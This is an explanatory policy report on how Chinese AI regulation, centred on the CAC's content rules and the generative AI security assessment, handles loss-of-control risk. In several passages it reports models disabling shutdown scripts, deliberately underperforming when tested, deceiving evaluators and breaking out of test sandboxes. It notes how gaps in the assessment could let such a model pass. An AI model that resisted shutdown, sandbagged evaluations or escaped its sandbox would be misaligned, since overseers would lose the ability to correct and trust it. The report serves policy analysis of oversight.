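# Loss-of-control risk in China's regulation of AI

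## What does "loss of control" mean, and what makes a Chinese rule binding?

China has no general AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and content regulator, leads on most binding AI rules, and a much larger body of standards and guidance supplements them. Some of that guidance concerns loss of control (失控), meaning AI behaviour that the people responsible can no longer direct, correct or stop.

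Chinese officials openly discuss the possibility of losing control of AI. In September 2024 a government-guided framework did not rule out that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Yet the rules under which the state can punish an AI company deal mostly with content. Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, that the core driver of these rules has been control over politically sensitive material. Whether the rules reflect the warnings depends on what "loss of control" means and what makes a Chinese document binding.

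### Three senses of loss of control

Chinese writing on AI has no settled definition of 失控 (loss of control). Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, found none when writing the term's entry in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), and so proposed one. The bilingual glossary comes from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. Under Li's definition, an AI system is out of control if it fails to operate in line with human-intended objectives, or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

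The "or" makes this very wide. A customer-service bot that hands out refunds nobody authorised meets the definition, and so does a machine that no one on earth can switch off. A regulator would need quite different rules for the two. It helps to separate three senses and give each a name:

1. Malfunction: a deployed system goes wrong or exceeds its permissions, but people can still stop it.
2. Evasion: a model or agent evades its developer's limits, resists correction or misleads its testers. (An agent is an AI system that acts with some autonomy, usually by using tools.)
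3. General loss of human control: humans at large lose the ability to control AI.

Malfunction and evasion differ in whether human checks still work. An agent that deletes the wrong database has malfunctioned, as long as its operator can halt it. Rewriting the shutdown script so it can finish the job would be evasion, even if it did less damage.

TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, covers all three senses in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest version of guidance first issued in 2024. It does not use this three-way split, but its risk categories match it closely, though not exactly. Malfunction appears among the risks of applying AI, where the committee lists agents that call tools or reach resources beyond their authority because someone managed their permissions badly. Evasion appears among the risks inherent in models: to complete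 a task, a model may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A general escape from human control comes under "derivative" risks, alongside AI's effects on social structure and ethics. TC260 also counts an agent that launches a cyberattack on its own initiative, in pursuit of a legitimate task, as an application risk, although this is clearly evasion.

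The committee treats evasion as a present problem. It cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts, models that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and models that broke out of an isolated environment into real outside systems to raise a test score. The problem is not limited to American models. The Straits Times reported that in August 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

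Searching official texts for the characters 失控 ("loss of control") is a poor way to find any of this. TC260 headed its account of those cases "unintended autonomous behaviour" and did not use the word there. In the 2025 version of the framework, the word also covered terrorists learning from an AI model how to build nuclear or biological weapons, a usage that Tsinghua CISS records in its glossary. That scenario is misuse rather than loss of control over AI, because the AI does just what its user asks and the state loses control over dangerous knowledge.

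### Safety, security and "controllable"

The word 安全 (*anquan*) is hard to translate because it means both safety (a system does no harm by accident) and security (protection against attackers or threats to the state). On the bilingual cover of Framework 3.0, TC260 translated it as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in its own name. DataGuidance's *China* (2024), a news item on the framework's first version, uses "AI safety governance framework" in the headline and "Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework" in the sentence below it.

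A duty to carry out a 安全 assessment could mean testing whether a model obeys a shutdown command or whether it criticises the Communist Party, and you can only tell which from the list of things to test. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the main standard for generative AI services lists 31 risks. These cover content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability, but not models that deceive their testers.

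可控 (*kekong*), "controllable", does not specify who has control. It may be the user, since guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 reserve the final decision to users. It may be the company, which under the same guidelines should be able to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. Or it may be the state. TC260 wants regulators' test environments for new AI to be 可控, and its 2025 framework called for filters to keep generated content controllable and compliant. Sheehan and Singer combine these meanings when they describe the fear that AI could escape human, "and therefore the party's", control.

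In practice, a model can be controllable in one sense but not in another. A model that never produces a forbidden sentence is fully controllable from a censor's point of view, but it might still disable its own off switch.

### The ladder of instruments

Besides the CAC and TC260, two ministries come up repeatedly. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees telecommunications and the technology industries and plays a large part in industrial AI standards. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) handles research policy, including the ethics review of research. TC260 works under the CAC, drafting standards and guidance. It is not a regulator and cannot fine anyone.

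*Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues) describes a legal hierarchy of four tiers, from laws down to normative documents, with technical standards alongside the hierarchy. Dividing the standards and guidance more finely gives eight kinds of instrument.

| Instrument | Who issues it | AI example | What can follow from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (法律) | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, amended in October 2025 to mention AI | Any administrative penalty, up to detention; crimes go to the courts |
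| State Council regulation (行政法规) | State Council, the central government | Network data security regulations, in force since 2025 | Any administrative penalty short of detention |
| Departmental rule (部门规章) | One or more ministries or agencies | Interim measures on generative AI services, 2023 | Warning, circulated criticism or a capped fine; more only where a higher law provides it |
| Normative document (规范性文件) | Ministries, agencies, local governments | Joint guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | No penalty of its own |
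| Mandatory standard (GB) | State Council, or a body it authorises | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content | Ban on supply; penalties under product and consumer law |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | The State Council's standardisation department | GB/T 45654-2025, on generative AI services | None in itself |
| Technical document | TC260's secretariat | Emergency response guide for generative AI, 2025 | None |
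| Framework | TC260, under CAC guidance | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, 2026 | None |

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks the top three. A minister or agency head issues a departmental rule by signed order, which is a fairly reliable way to recognise one. When a subject falls under several departments, they must make the rule together or ask the State Council to make a regulation. The CAC issued the generative AI measures jointly with six other bodies, including MIIT and MOST.

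The same law requires departmental rules to implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without a basis in one of these, a rule may not add to anyone's obligations, so the CAC cannot create a duty to prevent self-replicating AI by rule alone. The 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law might provide that basis, since it added language on AI risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight, as Zhang and colleagues note. The network data regulations look less promising because they overlap with AI through data protection and content. Wang and colleagues, writing in late 2024, found no State Council regulation specifically about AI.

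Departmental rules rank lower and have less power to create penalties. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalties* (2021) lets a departmental rule elaborate on penalties that a higher law already provides. If no higher law covers the conduct, the rule can create only warnings, circulated criticism and fines within a limit that the State Council sets. The State Council's notice on applying the law, *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), sets that limit at 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000), or 200,000 yuan where the breach harms citizens' lives and health or financial security. Anything higher needs the State Council's approval. Fines of this size would matter little to a company that can train a frontier model, so a departmental rule has force mainly through the heavier penalties in a statute or the power to keep a service off the market.

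Officials regard notices, opinions and guidelines, known as normative documents, as binding. The State Council General Office's *国务院办公厅关于加强行政规范性文件制定和监督管理工作的通知* (2018), a notice on managing such documents, defines them as public documents that affect people's rights and obligations and have general binding force. But it forbids agencies to use them to create licences, penalties or compulsory measures, or to add to obligations unlawfully. A company that ignores a normative document therefore commits no punishable act by that alone, though it gives an agency a reason to use its existing powers. Jamie Horsley's *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents* adds that a person who challenges an official action in court can also ask the judges to review the document it was based on.

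The May 2026 guidance on agents seems, from its form, to belong in this category. The Straits Times reports that the guidance lists "operational loss of control" among security risks and requires developers to improve their ability to intervene. It is unclear how much force that requirement has in a document of this rank.

Standards are hard to place in a hierarchy of rules, because a mandatory standard can carry heavier penalties than a normative document from a more senior body. Article 25 of the *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017), in an English translation from SESEC, a European standards project in China, prohibits making, selling, importing or supplying a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. Violators face penalties under product quality and consumer protection law, an entry in their credit record and, in serious cases, prosecution.

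A recommended standard is voluntary until a company announces that it follows the standard. Companies must disclose which standards they apply, and a company is liable in civil law if its product or service falls short of a standard it has declared. Wang and colleagues point out that companies also have an incentive to comply, because compliance can earn them a presumption that they have met their legal duties, or count in their favour in court.

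The texts at the bottom have no legal consequences of their own. In the preface to *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to using AI securely, TC260's secretariat describes its practice guides as standards-related technical documents for publicising standards and giving practical advice. The frameworks lack even that connection to a particular standard. *China*, an overview of the 2024 version by the lawyer Dehao Zhang, classes it as neither a mandatory law or regulation nor a national standard. The third version also came from TC260, which prepared it under CAC guidance and released it on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

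### A four-part test

An official warning about loss of control can be sincere and still oblige nobody to do anything. Four questions help to tell whether a given text goes further:

1. Is the instrument binding?
2. Does it name the hazard, or an equivalent?
3. Does it put a duty on an identifiable party?
4. Is there a sanction for breach, or a permission that the authorities can withhold?

The words "or an equivalent" cover rules that address loss of control without using the term 失控. For example, a rule requiring developers to check whether a model conceals its abilities would deal with evasion even if it never used the term. The third question excludes aspirations, such as TC260's principle that AI should always stay under human control, because they aren't addressed to anyone in particular. A provision that developers must be able to block an agent's actions would meet this test. The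 fourth question includes withheld permission because a delayed launch can cost a company far more than a fine of 100,000 yuan, and filing a generative AI service with the CAC is in practice a condition of launch.

Framework 3.0 names every sense of loss of control but fails on the first question. The generative AI measures do well on the first, third and fourth questions but less well on the second. As Zhang and colleagues summarise them, providers must show that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination, deal fairly, respect individual rights and are adequately transparent and reliable. "Reliable" could arguably cover some malfunctions, but it is hard to see how it would cover a model that behaves reliably whenever it detects a test. Each sense of loss of control therefore needs its own answer, even within a single rule.

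## Why is China's AI regulation organised around content services and the Cyberspace Administration?

The generative AI measures focus on content largely because the CAC drafted them. The CAC policed websites for years before it regulated AI, and it began regulating AI because it was worried about what text and images were reaching the Chinese public.

### A regulator from the propaganda system

In May 2011 the State Council's General Office set up the CAC's predecessor, the State Internet Information Office, to clean up the internet, manage online news and other content, and punish websites that broke the rules. The new office belonged to the Communist Party's propaganda system, as Jamie Horsley recounts in DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022). The office's first director also headed the party's External Propaganda Office.

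In 2014 the State Council reorganised the office, authorised it to manage online content and enforce the law in that area, and gave it its present English name, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It also became the staff office of a party group on cybersecurity that Xi Jinping chaired. Since 2018 the CAC has been directly under the party's Central Committee rather than the State Council, though it still uses its state name when it makes rules and imposes fines.

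The powers of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) have grown well beyond content. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 put it in charge of coordinating cybersecurity policy, and two laws of 2021 added data security and personal information to its remit. But the Cybersecurity Law also confirmed the CAC as the main regulator of online content, after officials had identified undesirable content as a key cybersecurity risk, according to The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023). This helps explain why a "security assessment" in China can consist largely of political questions.

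Horsley found that the CAC's power to make rules on its own was clear for online content and for sending data abroad, but unclear for most other matters. CAC officials who want to regulate a new technology quickly therefore have the clearest legal authority when they treat it as a content problem.

### How one trigger passed through three sets of rules

In November 2018 the CAC issued rules requiring security assessments for internet services with "public-opinion attributes or social-mobilisation capacity", meaning the power to influence opinion or prompt people to act together. It had introduced a similar assessment a year earlier for new technologies in online news. The 2018 rules cover services based on their likely effect on the public, whether or not they use AI, so a very capable AI system with no audience would not trigger an assessment.

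By then the CAC was already in conflict with ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok, over a recommendation algorithm. ByteDance's news app, Toutiao, used the algorithm to pick stories that matched each reader's interests. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app needed no editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its users values. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied the same month that editors-in-chief were needed even more in an age of algorithms. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

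In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Matt Sheehan (2024) sees this dispute as the origin of China's first major rules on algorithms. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for choosing a headline, but at Toutiao there was no such person. The party feared losing control of the news rather than of the AI itself.

The CAC first issued a stopgap in December 2019, a broad content rule directing platforms to use their algorithms to promote "positive" information. Its recommendation-algorithm provisions, which took effect in March 2022, require platforms to intervene manually in lists of hot topics and to let users switch recommendations off. They also reuse a criterion from the CAC's 2018 rules, so a provider whose algorithm has public-opinion attributes or social-mobilisation capacity must enter it in a new algorithm registry and submit a security self-assessment.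 Sheehan thinks the CAC probably modelled the self-assessment on its 2018 rules.

The deep-synthesis provisions of January 2023 grew out of a different worry, about faked video and audio. In February 2019 an internet user known as Face Change Bro swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The clip spread quickly, and within two days he had taken it down and apologised. By April a committee of the legislature was proposing that the civil code ban such uses of a person's likeness. In August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store, and two months later the CAC issued hurried rules on faked audio and video.

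"Deep synthesis" is the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, sound or video. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, had promoted the term because it sounded less alarming than "deepfakes". Sheehan suggests this may have partly backfired, since the regulators adopted both the term and Tencent's much wider definition. Providers again had to use the registry if they met the 2018 trigger.

The CAC and two ministries signed the deep-synthesis provisions on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On paper the provisions already covered chatbots, because they applied to generated text, but CAC officials judged them inadequate. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, gives two reasons. Labels are a sensible remedy for fake videos but a poor one for a general-purpose system that writes text, and the provisions applied only to services delivered over the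 internet, so they missed generative systems running offline. The CAC published draft measures for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August, with the same trigger from 2018 and the same registry for providers.

### Small, fast, flexible

Chinese officials sum up their approach to rule-making with the catchphrase *xiao, kuai, ling*, or "small, fast, flexible". *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes how they write a narrow rule for one problem, leave many of the details to technical standards, and issue another rule when the first proves inadequate. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is a single law covering nearly all uses of AI.

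The registry's function changed substantially as regulators reused it. Chinese authorities have long kept registers of things as varied as construction projects and the colours of cars, and the CAC had already created one for blockchain services in 2019. Registration normally just gives the state a record. One adviser on the recommendation-algorithm provisions had pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its own agencies use, which is only a transparency measure. After ChatGPT's release, however, the CAC began to withhold acceptance of a filing until it was satisfied with the model. This made the registry something close to a licensing system, although the 2023 measures did not rewrite the registration procedure.

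When CAC staff first met ByteDance to discuss its algorithms, they understood so little of the technology that the company's representatives resorted to metaphors to explain it. Sheehan wrote in 2026 that years of such meetings have given the regulators a much better grasp of the technology and made enforcement more reasonable. This is one analyst's judgement, made while arguing that regulation need not hold back an AI industry, but it is consistent with what happened to the registry.

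### From the draft to the final generative AI measures

The April 2023 draft required developers to guarantee that a language model's answers would be true. No developer knew how to do this, because language models learn from vast amounts of text, some of it false. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) compares the draft with the final text and finds that the CAC relaxed most of the draft's strict requirements.

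| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Not confined to public-facing services | Only services offered to the public in China |
| Accuracy | Providers must ensure that training data and output are true and accurate | Providers must take appropriate steps towards this |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months | No deadline for retraining |
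| Misuse by users | Suspend or end the service, even for breaches of social or commercial ethics | A warning or restriction may be enough, and only illegal conduct counts |
| Profiling of users | Banned | Ban removed |
| Issued by | The CAC alone | The CAC and six other bodies |

The change in scope matters most for loss of control because it allowed companies and universities to develop and use generative AI outside these measures, as long as they do not offer it to the public.

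Some of the pressure to loosen the draft rules came from outside government. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggested amendments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and technology companies lobbied quietly. Baidu had a particular interest because it had opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users a month before the draft appeared.

The most likely source of pressure inside government was the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency. It had signed neither of the two earlier sets of rules, but it is the second signatory of the final measures, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. Carnegie treats the order of signatures as a rough measure of influence. Angela Zhang reads the final measures as a compromise after intense negotiation, in which officials who favoured AI development prevailed over those who wanted strict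 controls.

All this is inferred from the signatures and the text, which don't show which agency was behind each deletion. Other bodies often join the CAC between a draft and a final rule. Three did so on the recommendation-algorithm provisions, and one of them, the market regulator, most likely made that text stricter by adding a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition. Extra signatories can therefore lead to more duties as well as fewer. The NDRC probably did want a lighter text in 2023, given its job and the direction of the changes, but the evidence is circumstantial.

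### Why content?

The obvious explanation is that the party wants to control information. In 2016 MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, found that the party considered information control an essential part of national security and that the CAC focused on it rather than on stopping hackers. In a 2023 paper, Sheehan ranks it as the overriding goal of the AI rules, ahead of addressing AI's social effects and helping Chinese companies lead. The rules' first target was recommendation algorithms, which hardly featured in debates about AI regulation abroad, and the provisions on them do not contain the words "artificial intelligence". A government mainly worried about AI as a technology would probably have started elsewhere.

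Information control explains the treatment of chatbots less well. Carnegie points out that a chatbot gives each answer to one user, so a forbidden remark about Taiwan or Tiananmen does far less damage there than in a viral post. Yet chatbots faced the stricter check. Their providers had to satisfy the CAC before launch, while providers of recommendation algorithms could file up to ten working days after starting their service. Officials may not have seen chatbots as the smaller censorship risk in 2023, when the technology was new to them.

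Angela Zhang offers another explanation, path dependence, in which earlier choices shape later ones because the procedures and staff are already in place. Chinese authorities have issued more than 30 sets of rules on online content since the State Council's first measures on internet information services in 2000. By the time ChatGPT appeared, the CAC already had an assessment, a trigger and a registry it could use, so it had little reason to start again from nothing.

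Wang and colleagues studied autonomous driving and AI in finance, two fields outside the CAC's core business, and found rules built on pilot projects, data protection and public safety. So the focus on content seems to come from the CAC rather than from AI itself. Path dependence cannot fully explain this focus, because someone first had to put a content regulator in charge. The CAC campaigned for the role, and in December 2020 the party's Central Committee named both recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among the subjects that needed rules.

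Angela Zhang's main argument is that the Chinese state has little reason to regulate AI companies harshly, because it makes AI policy but also invests in the companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. She thinks the generative AI measures give the public little real protection and mostly serve to reassure investors. The timing of the measures is consistent with this. Carnegie describes a cycle in which the party tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind, and in 2023 it felt behind. ChatGPT had embarrassed Chinese developers, the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June, a month before the final measures came out.

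The wish to protect industry doesn't explain the requirements the measures keep, although it does explain what they leave out. A government that cared only about growth would be unlikely to have made companies vet their models for political answers. Sheehan reports that some companies waited months for approval and that others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.

Ordinary complaints about technology companies also shaped the regulations. In 2016 a student died after bogus medical treatment he had found through a Baidu advertisement, and the legal scholar Liu Deliang responded with what may be the first public call in China for an algorithm registry. In 2020 a magazine described how delivery apps set such tight schedules that riders ran red lights to keep up. The recommendation-algorithm provisions now require companies to protect workers whose hours and pay are set by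 algorithms, and advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that the article was the reason. The CAC monitors online discussion as part of its job, so it notices public outcry unusually quickly.

The CAC added most of these protections to rules it was already writing for other reasons. Deepfakes are the exception, because alarm over face-swapping began with privacy and people's rights over their own image, and concern about political fakes became prominent later.

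Information control best explains why China began regulating algorithms when it did. Path dependence best explains why a 2023 rule on chatbots still used a criterion written for internet services in 2018. The reason the rules focus on content affects how hard it would be to extend them to loss of control. If the reason is path dependence, a new rule or a different lead agency could change the focus fairly easily. Protecting industry would be a harder obstacle, because a duty to test models for evasion before release would fall on the research and development that the final version of the 2023 rule had just exempted.

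### What the design does well, and what it cannot rank

The CAC published a draft of its generative AI measures less than five months after ChatGPT's release and a final text three months later. In the Toutiao affair, officials had no editor to blame. The measures solve that problem by treating the service provider as the producer of whatever its model generates. Companies are also using the registry. By Carnegie's count, providers filed 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Carnegie considers many provisions of the first two sets of rules too vague to enforce, though, such as the duty to "actively transmit positive energy".

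China's rules place duties on offering an AI service to the public, not on building or holding a capable model. The heaviest duties, filing and passing an assessment, apply to public services that could sway opinion or mobilise people. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a paper on certifying AI systems, concludes that China classifies risk mainly by a system's capacity to shape political discourse. The paper contrasts this with Europe's concern for individual rights, but China's approach differs just as sharply from classifying risk by capability. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a crude measure of what a model can do. China's 2018 trigger for assessment includes no measure of capability or of how far a system can act without a person's approval.

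The generative AI measures do not apply to an agent that a company uses only internally, even if the agent runs the company's servers and can delete data and spend money. A much weaker chatbot that discusses the news with the public would probably have to file. These priorities make sense for censorship but are close to backwards for malfunction or evasion, since the agent can do real damage before anyone notices, while the chatbot can mostly just say something wrong.

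In practice the two rankings overlap somewhat. A company that has trained a powerful model usually wants the public to use it, so many of the strongest models will end up in the registry anyway. But they enter it at launch, when regulators examine them as publishers of content.

Defenders of the Chinese approach reasonably reply that a registry built for content need not stay confined to it. Sheehan's 2023 paper compares the registry to scaffolding that regulators can reuse for each new rule, changing the questions each time. They have already extended their rules to the labelling of AI-generated content, psychological harm and job losses. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on AI companions, services that simulate a human relationship, and a University of Cologne blog post notes that Chinese regulators now treat emotional dependence as a separate category of risk.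 The assessment designed for news apps in 2017 was not meant to address that risk. In principle the CAC could also add a question about whether a model resists shutdown.

The people involved have also moved from content regulation towards AI safety. In 2019 the Cyberspace Administration asked an industry alliance to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Shi Lin, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, led the work. When the alliance set up a committee on AI safety and security in 2023, Shi also led it.

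Labels and limits on emotional dependence both concern what a service does to its users, so the old trigger needed little adjustment. But adding a question about shutdown to the registry would be of limited use if only public-facing services had to answer it. Extending the registry to loss of control would require a new trigger, based on a system's capabilities or access, and technical tests that the CAC has little experience judging. It might also require a different agency. In 2023 Sheehan doubted that the CAC could remain the lead regulator once regulation moved on to areas such as autonomous vehicles and frontier AI research, where MIIT and MOST have stronger claims. Carnegie's 2025 history of Chinese AI policy lists the key agencies for each period since 2017, but puts "TBD" for the current period, which began with DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025.

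## What must a provider do before and after launching an AI service?

A Beijing start-up that has trained its own language model and wants to offer it to the Chinese public as a chatbot must follow the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the generative AI measures). The measures have only 24 articles, and the most demanding one, Article 17, is a few lines long. Most of the company's work will go into a security assessment whose details come from a technical standard.

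### When the measures start to apply

Article 2 limits the measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that do not offer their generative AI to that public, however capable their models are.

A company that plans to launch a service has to consider the rules during development, because the assessment covers how it chose, filtered and labelled its training data. Article 7 requires lawful data sources, respect for intellectual property and a legal basis for using personal information. The measures therefore apply to development, but only for models intended for release and only on the matters the assessment covers.

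Once the chatbot is open to the public, the articles on content and user protection apply whatever its size. Article 17 also requires a security assessment and algorithm filing for services with "public-opinion attributes or social-mobilisation capacity", a criterion the CAC took from its 2018 rules. Those rules cover forums, chat groups, short video, live streaming and any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can mobilise people to act. The CAC has applied the criterion to chatbots from the beginning, so the start-up would be unwise to rely on the argument that a chatbot that talks to one user at a time does not obviously fit it.

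Our start-up could avoid much of the work by building on somebody else's model. A product that directly calls a model already on file only has to register with the local cyberspace office, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice on recent filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Our start-up has its own model, so it needs a full filing.

### Two filings

Under Article 17, the algorithm filing follows the recommendation-algorithm provisions of 2022. The company submits its name, the form and field of its service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, lists five types of algorithm under those provisions, including personalised feeds, search filters and scheduling systems. A chatbot belongs to the "generation and synthesis" type. If the company also supplies its model to other companies' apps, it may have to file again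 as a "technical supporter" under the deep-synthesis provisions.

Filing the generative AI service itself is a separate procedure that Article 17 does not describe, and it works as a condition of launch. The company must submit a report on its security assessment, so it has to carry out the assessment first.

### What the assessment measures

The detailed test first appeared in final form in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document usually known as TC260-003. SESEC describes it as setting a clear standard for the assessment in Article 17. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), is a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, that took effect on 1 November 2025. Some of the companies that have to take the test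 helped to draft the new standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

Both versions list the same 31 risks in five groups, with slightly different wording. They also set a minimum number of test questions and, for the first two groups, a minimum number of filtering keywords.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk | Keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 | 200 |
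| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 | No minimum |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, privacy, reputation | 20 | No minimum |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful content in medicine or automatic control | 20 | No minimum |

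These groups follow the duties in Article 4 of the Interim Measures almost item by item. Control over the model is missing from Article 4, which is probably why it is also missing from the list.

The start-up begins with its training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, it checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not collect from that source. It checks again after collection and discards the source's data if the share is above 5%. Staff then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training data, and at least 96% of them must be free of such material. Software also checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that portion must pass. Under the newer standard, the start-up repeats these checks for each type of data, so a model trained on text and images needs two sets of checks.

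Next the company tests the model's answers. It builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and draws at least 1,000 of them at random. At least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk. This rate applies before any filter removes bad answers, which may be why TC260 tolerates one failure in ten. The filter uses a list of at least 10,000 keywords. The company should update the keywords every week and the questions every month.

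The last test measures refusals and requires two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the chatbot should refuse, covering the 17 risks in the first two groups. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, as well as gender and health. The company draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China.

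Levy and Perl write that no major regulatory framework, including China's, states acceptable risk in measurable terms, which is hard to reconcile with a standard that has a 90% pass mark. Their doubt that benchmark scores predict behaviour in use is better supported. They cite experiments in which trivial changes to the form of a prompt made leading models switch between refusing and complying in 5% to 20% of cases. A chatbot that refuses exactly 95% of the forbidden questions could easily fall below the required rate if someone rephrased them.

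The 90% is also an average over the whole bank. A risk with 20 questions makes up 1% of a bank of 2,000, so a model that failed every question on it would lose only about one percentage point. Even a risk in the first group, such as inciting subversion, accounts for only 2.5% at the minimum size, though a CAC reviewer would presumably not overlook a chatbot that failed all those questions. If TC260 extended the test to loss of control by adding "resists shutdown" as a thirty-second risk with 20 questions, a model could get all of them wrong and still pass comfortably.

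Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful. They see the numerical thresholds as a sign that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based" safety standards, and the assessment as a foundation for tests of more severe risks. The standard does show that Chinese regulators are comfortable setting numerical thresholds, but these apply to content rather than capability, and they stay the same however capable the model becomes. A test for dangerous capabilities would need a threshold that a single serious failure could trigger.

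### What changed between the versions

TC260 published a first draft of the test in October 2023 and the final technical document on 29 February 2024. A draft of the national standard followed on 17 May 2024, and the final standard on 25 April 2025. The main figures hardly changed between the two final texts, but the test went from a technical document to a national standard, and several duties were added or dropped.

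| Subject | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on unlawful material in a data source | 5%, required | 5%, required |
| Pass rate for generated content | 90%, required | 90%, required |
| Refusal rates and final checks on training data | Required | Same figures, in a reference annex |
| Size of question banks and keyword list | Recommended | Same figures, in a reference annex |
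| Building on another company's model | Only if that model is on file | No such rule |
| Supply chain for chips and software | Provider must assess it | No such rule |
| Backdoors hidden in the model | No specific rule | Provider must check regularly and fix them |
| Models running on phones and other devices | No specific rule | Activation, local filtering, logs and updates |
| Users who keep entering unlawful material | Suspend after three times in a row or five in a day | Provider sets and publishes the number |
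| Deception, self-replication and self-modification | Provider must be cautious | No mention |

Neither document is binding in itself, so "required" here means required by the text. The Chinese text of TC260-003 uses 应 ("shall") for the pass and refusal rates and 宜 ("should") for the sizes of the question banks and keyword list. A company that fell short on a "should" could still report that it met all the requirements. In the 2025 standard, the 90% pass rate and the 5% source limit are in the main text, and the other figures are in an annex marked 资料性 ("for reference") in the Chinese version. But the standard's introduction says that it supports filing, testing and evaluation, so a company that ignored the annex would be taking a risk with the regulator that handles its filing.

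An earlier change may matter more for loss of control. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) required a provider to repeat the assessment after an important model update and then file again with the regulator. The final 2024 document and the 2025 standard require only the new assessment, which the company does itself. The standard does not require the company to tell the CAC even if the new version can use tools or run unattended for hours and the old one could only chat.

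### The clause on deception and self-replication

One version of the test, TC260-003, did mention AI that might evade control. Its general provisions told providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI and to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. In the same sentence, it told them to focus on the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, which is misuse.

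The clause was worded as a requirement, with the same verb, 应 ("shall"), that TC260 used for the pass rates, but it had little force in practice. TC260 told providers to assess themselves against chapters 5 to 8, and the clause was in chapter 4. It had no test or threshold, and the report that a company submits with its filing had no place for it. It is also unclear what would breach a duty to "pay close attention". The start-up could have trained a model that copied itself to another server, not mentioned it, and still submitted a report with full marks.

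The clause names a hazard and addresses an identifiable party, which are two of the four conditions a warning must meet to oblige anyone to act. It does not meet the other two, because the document was not binding and a breach had no consequence.

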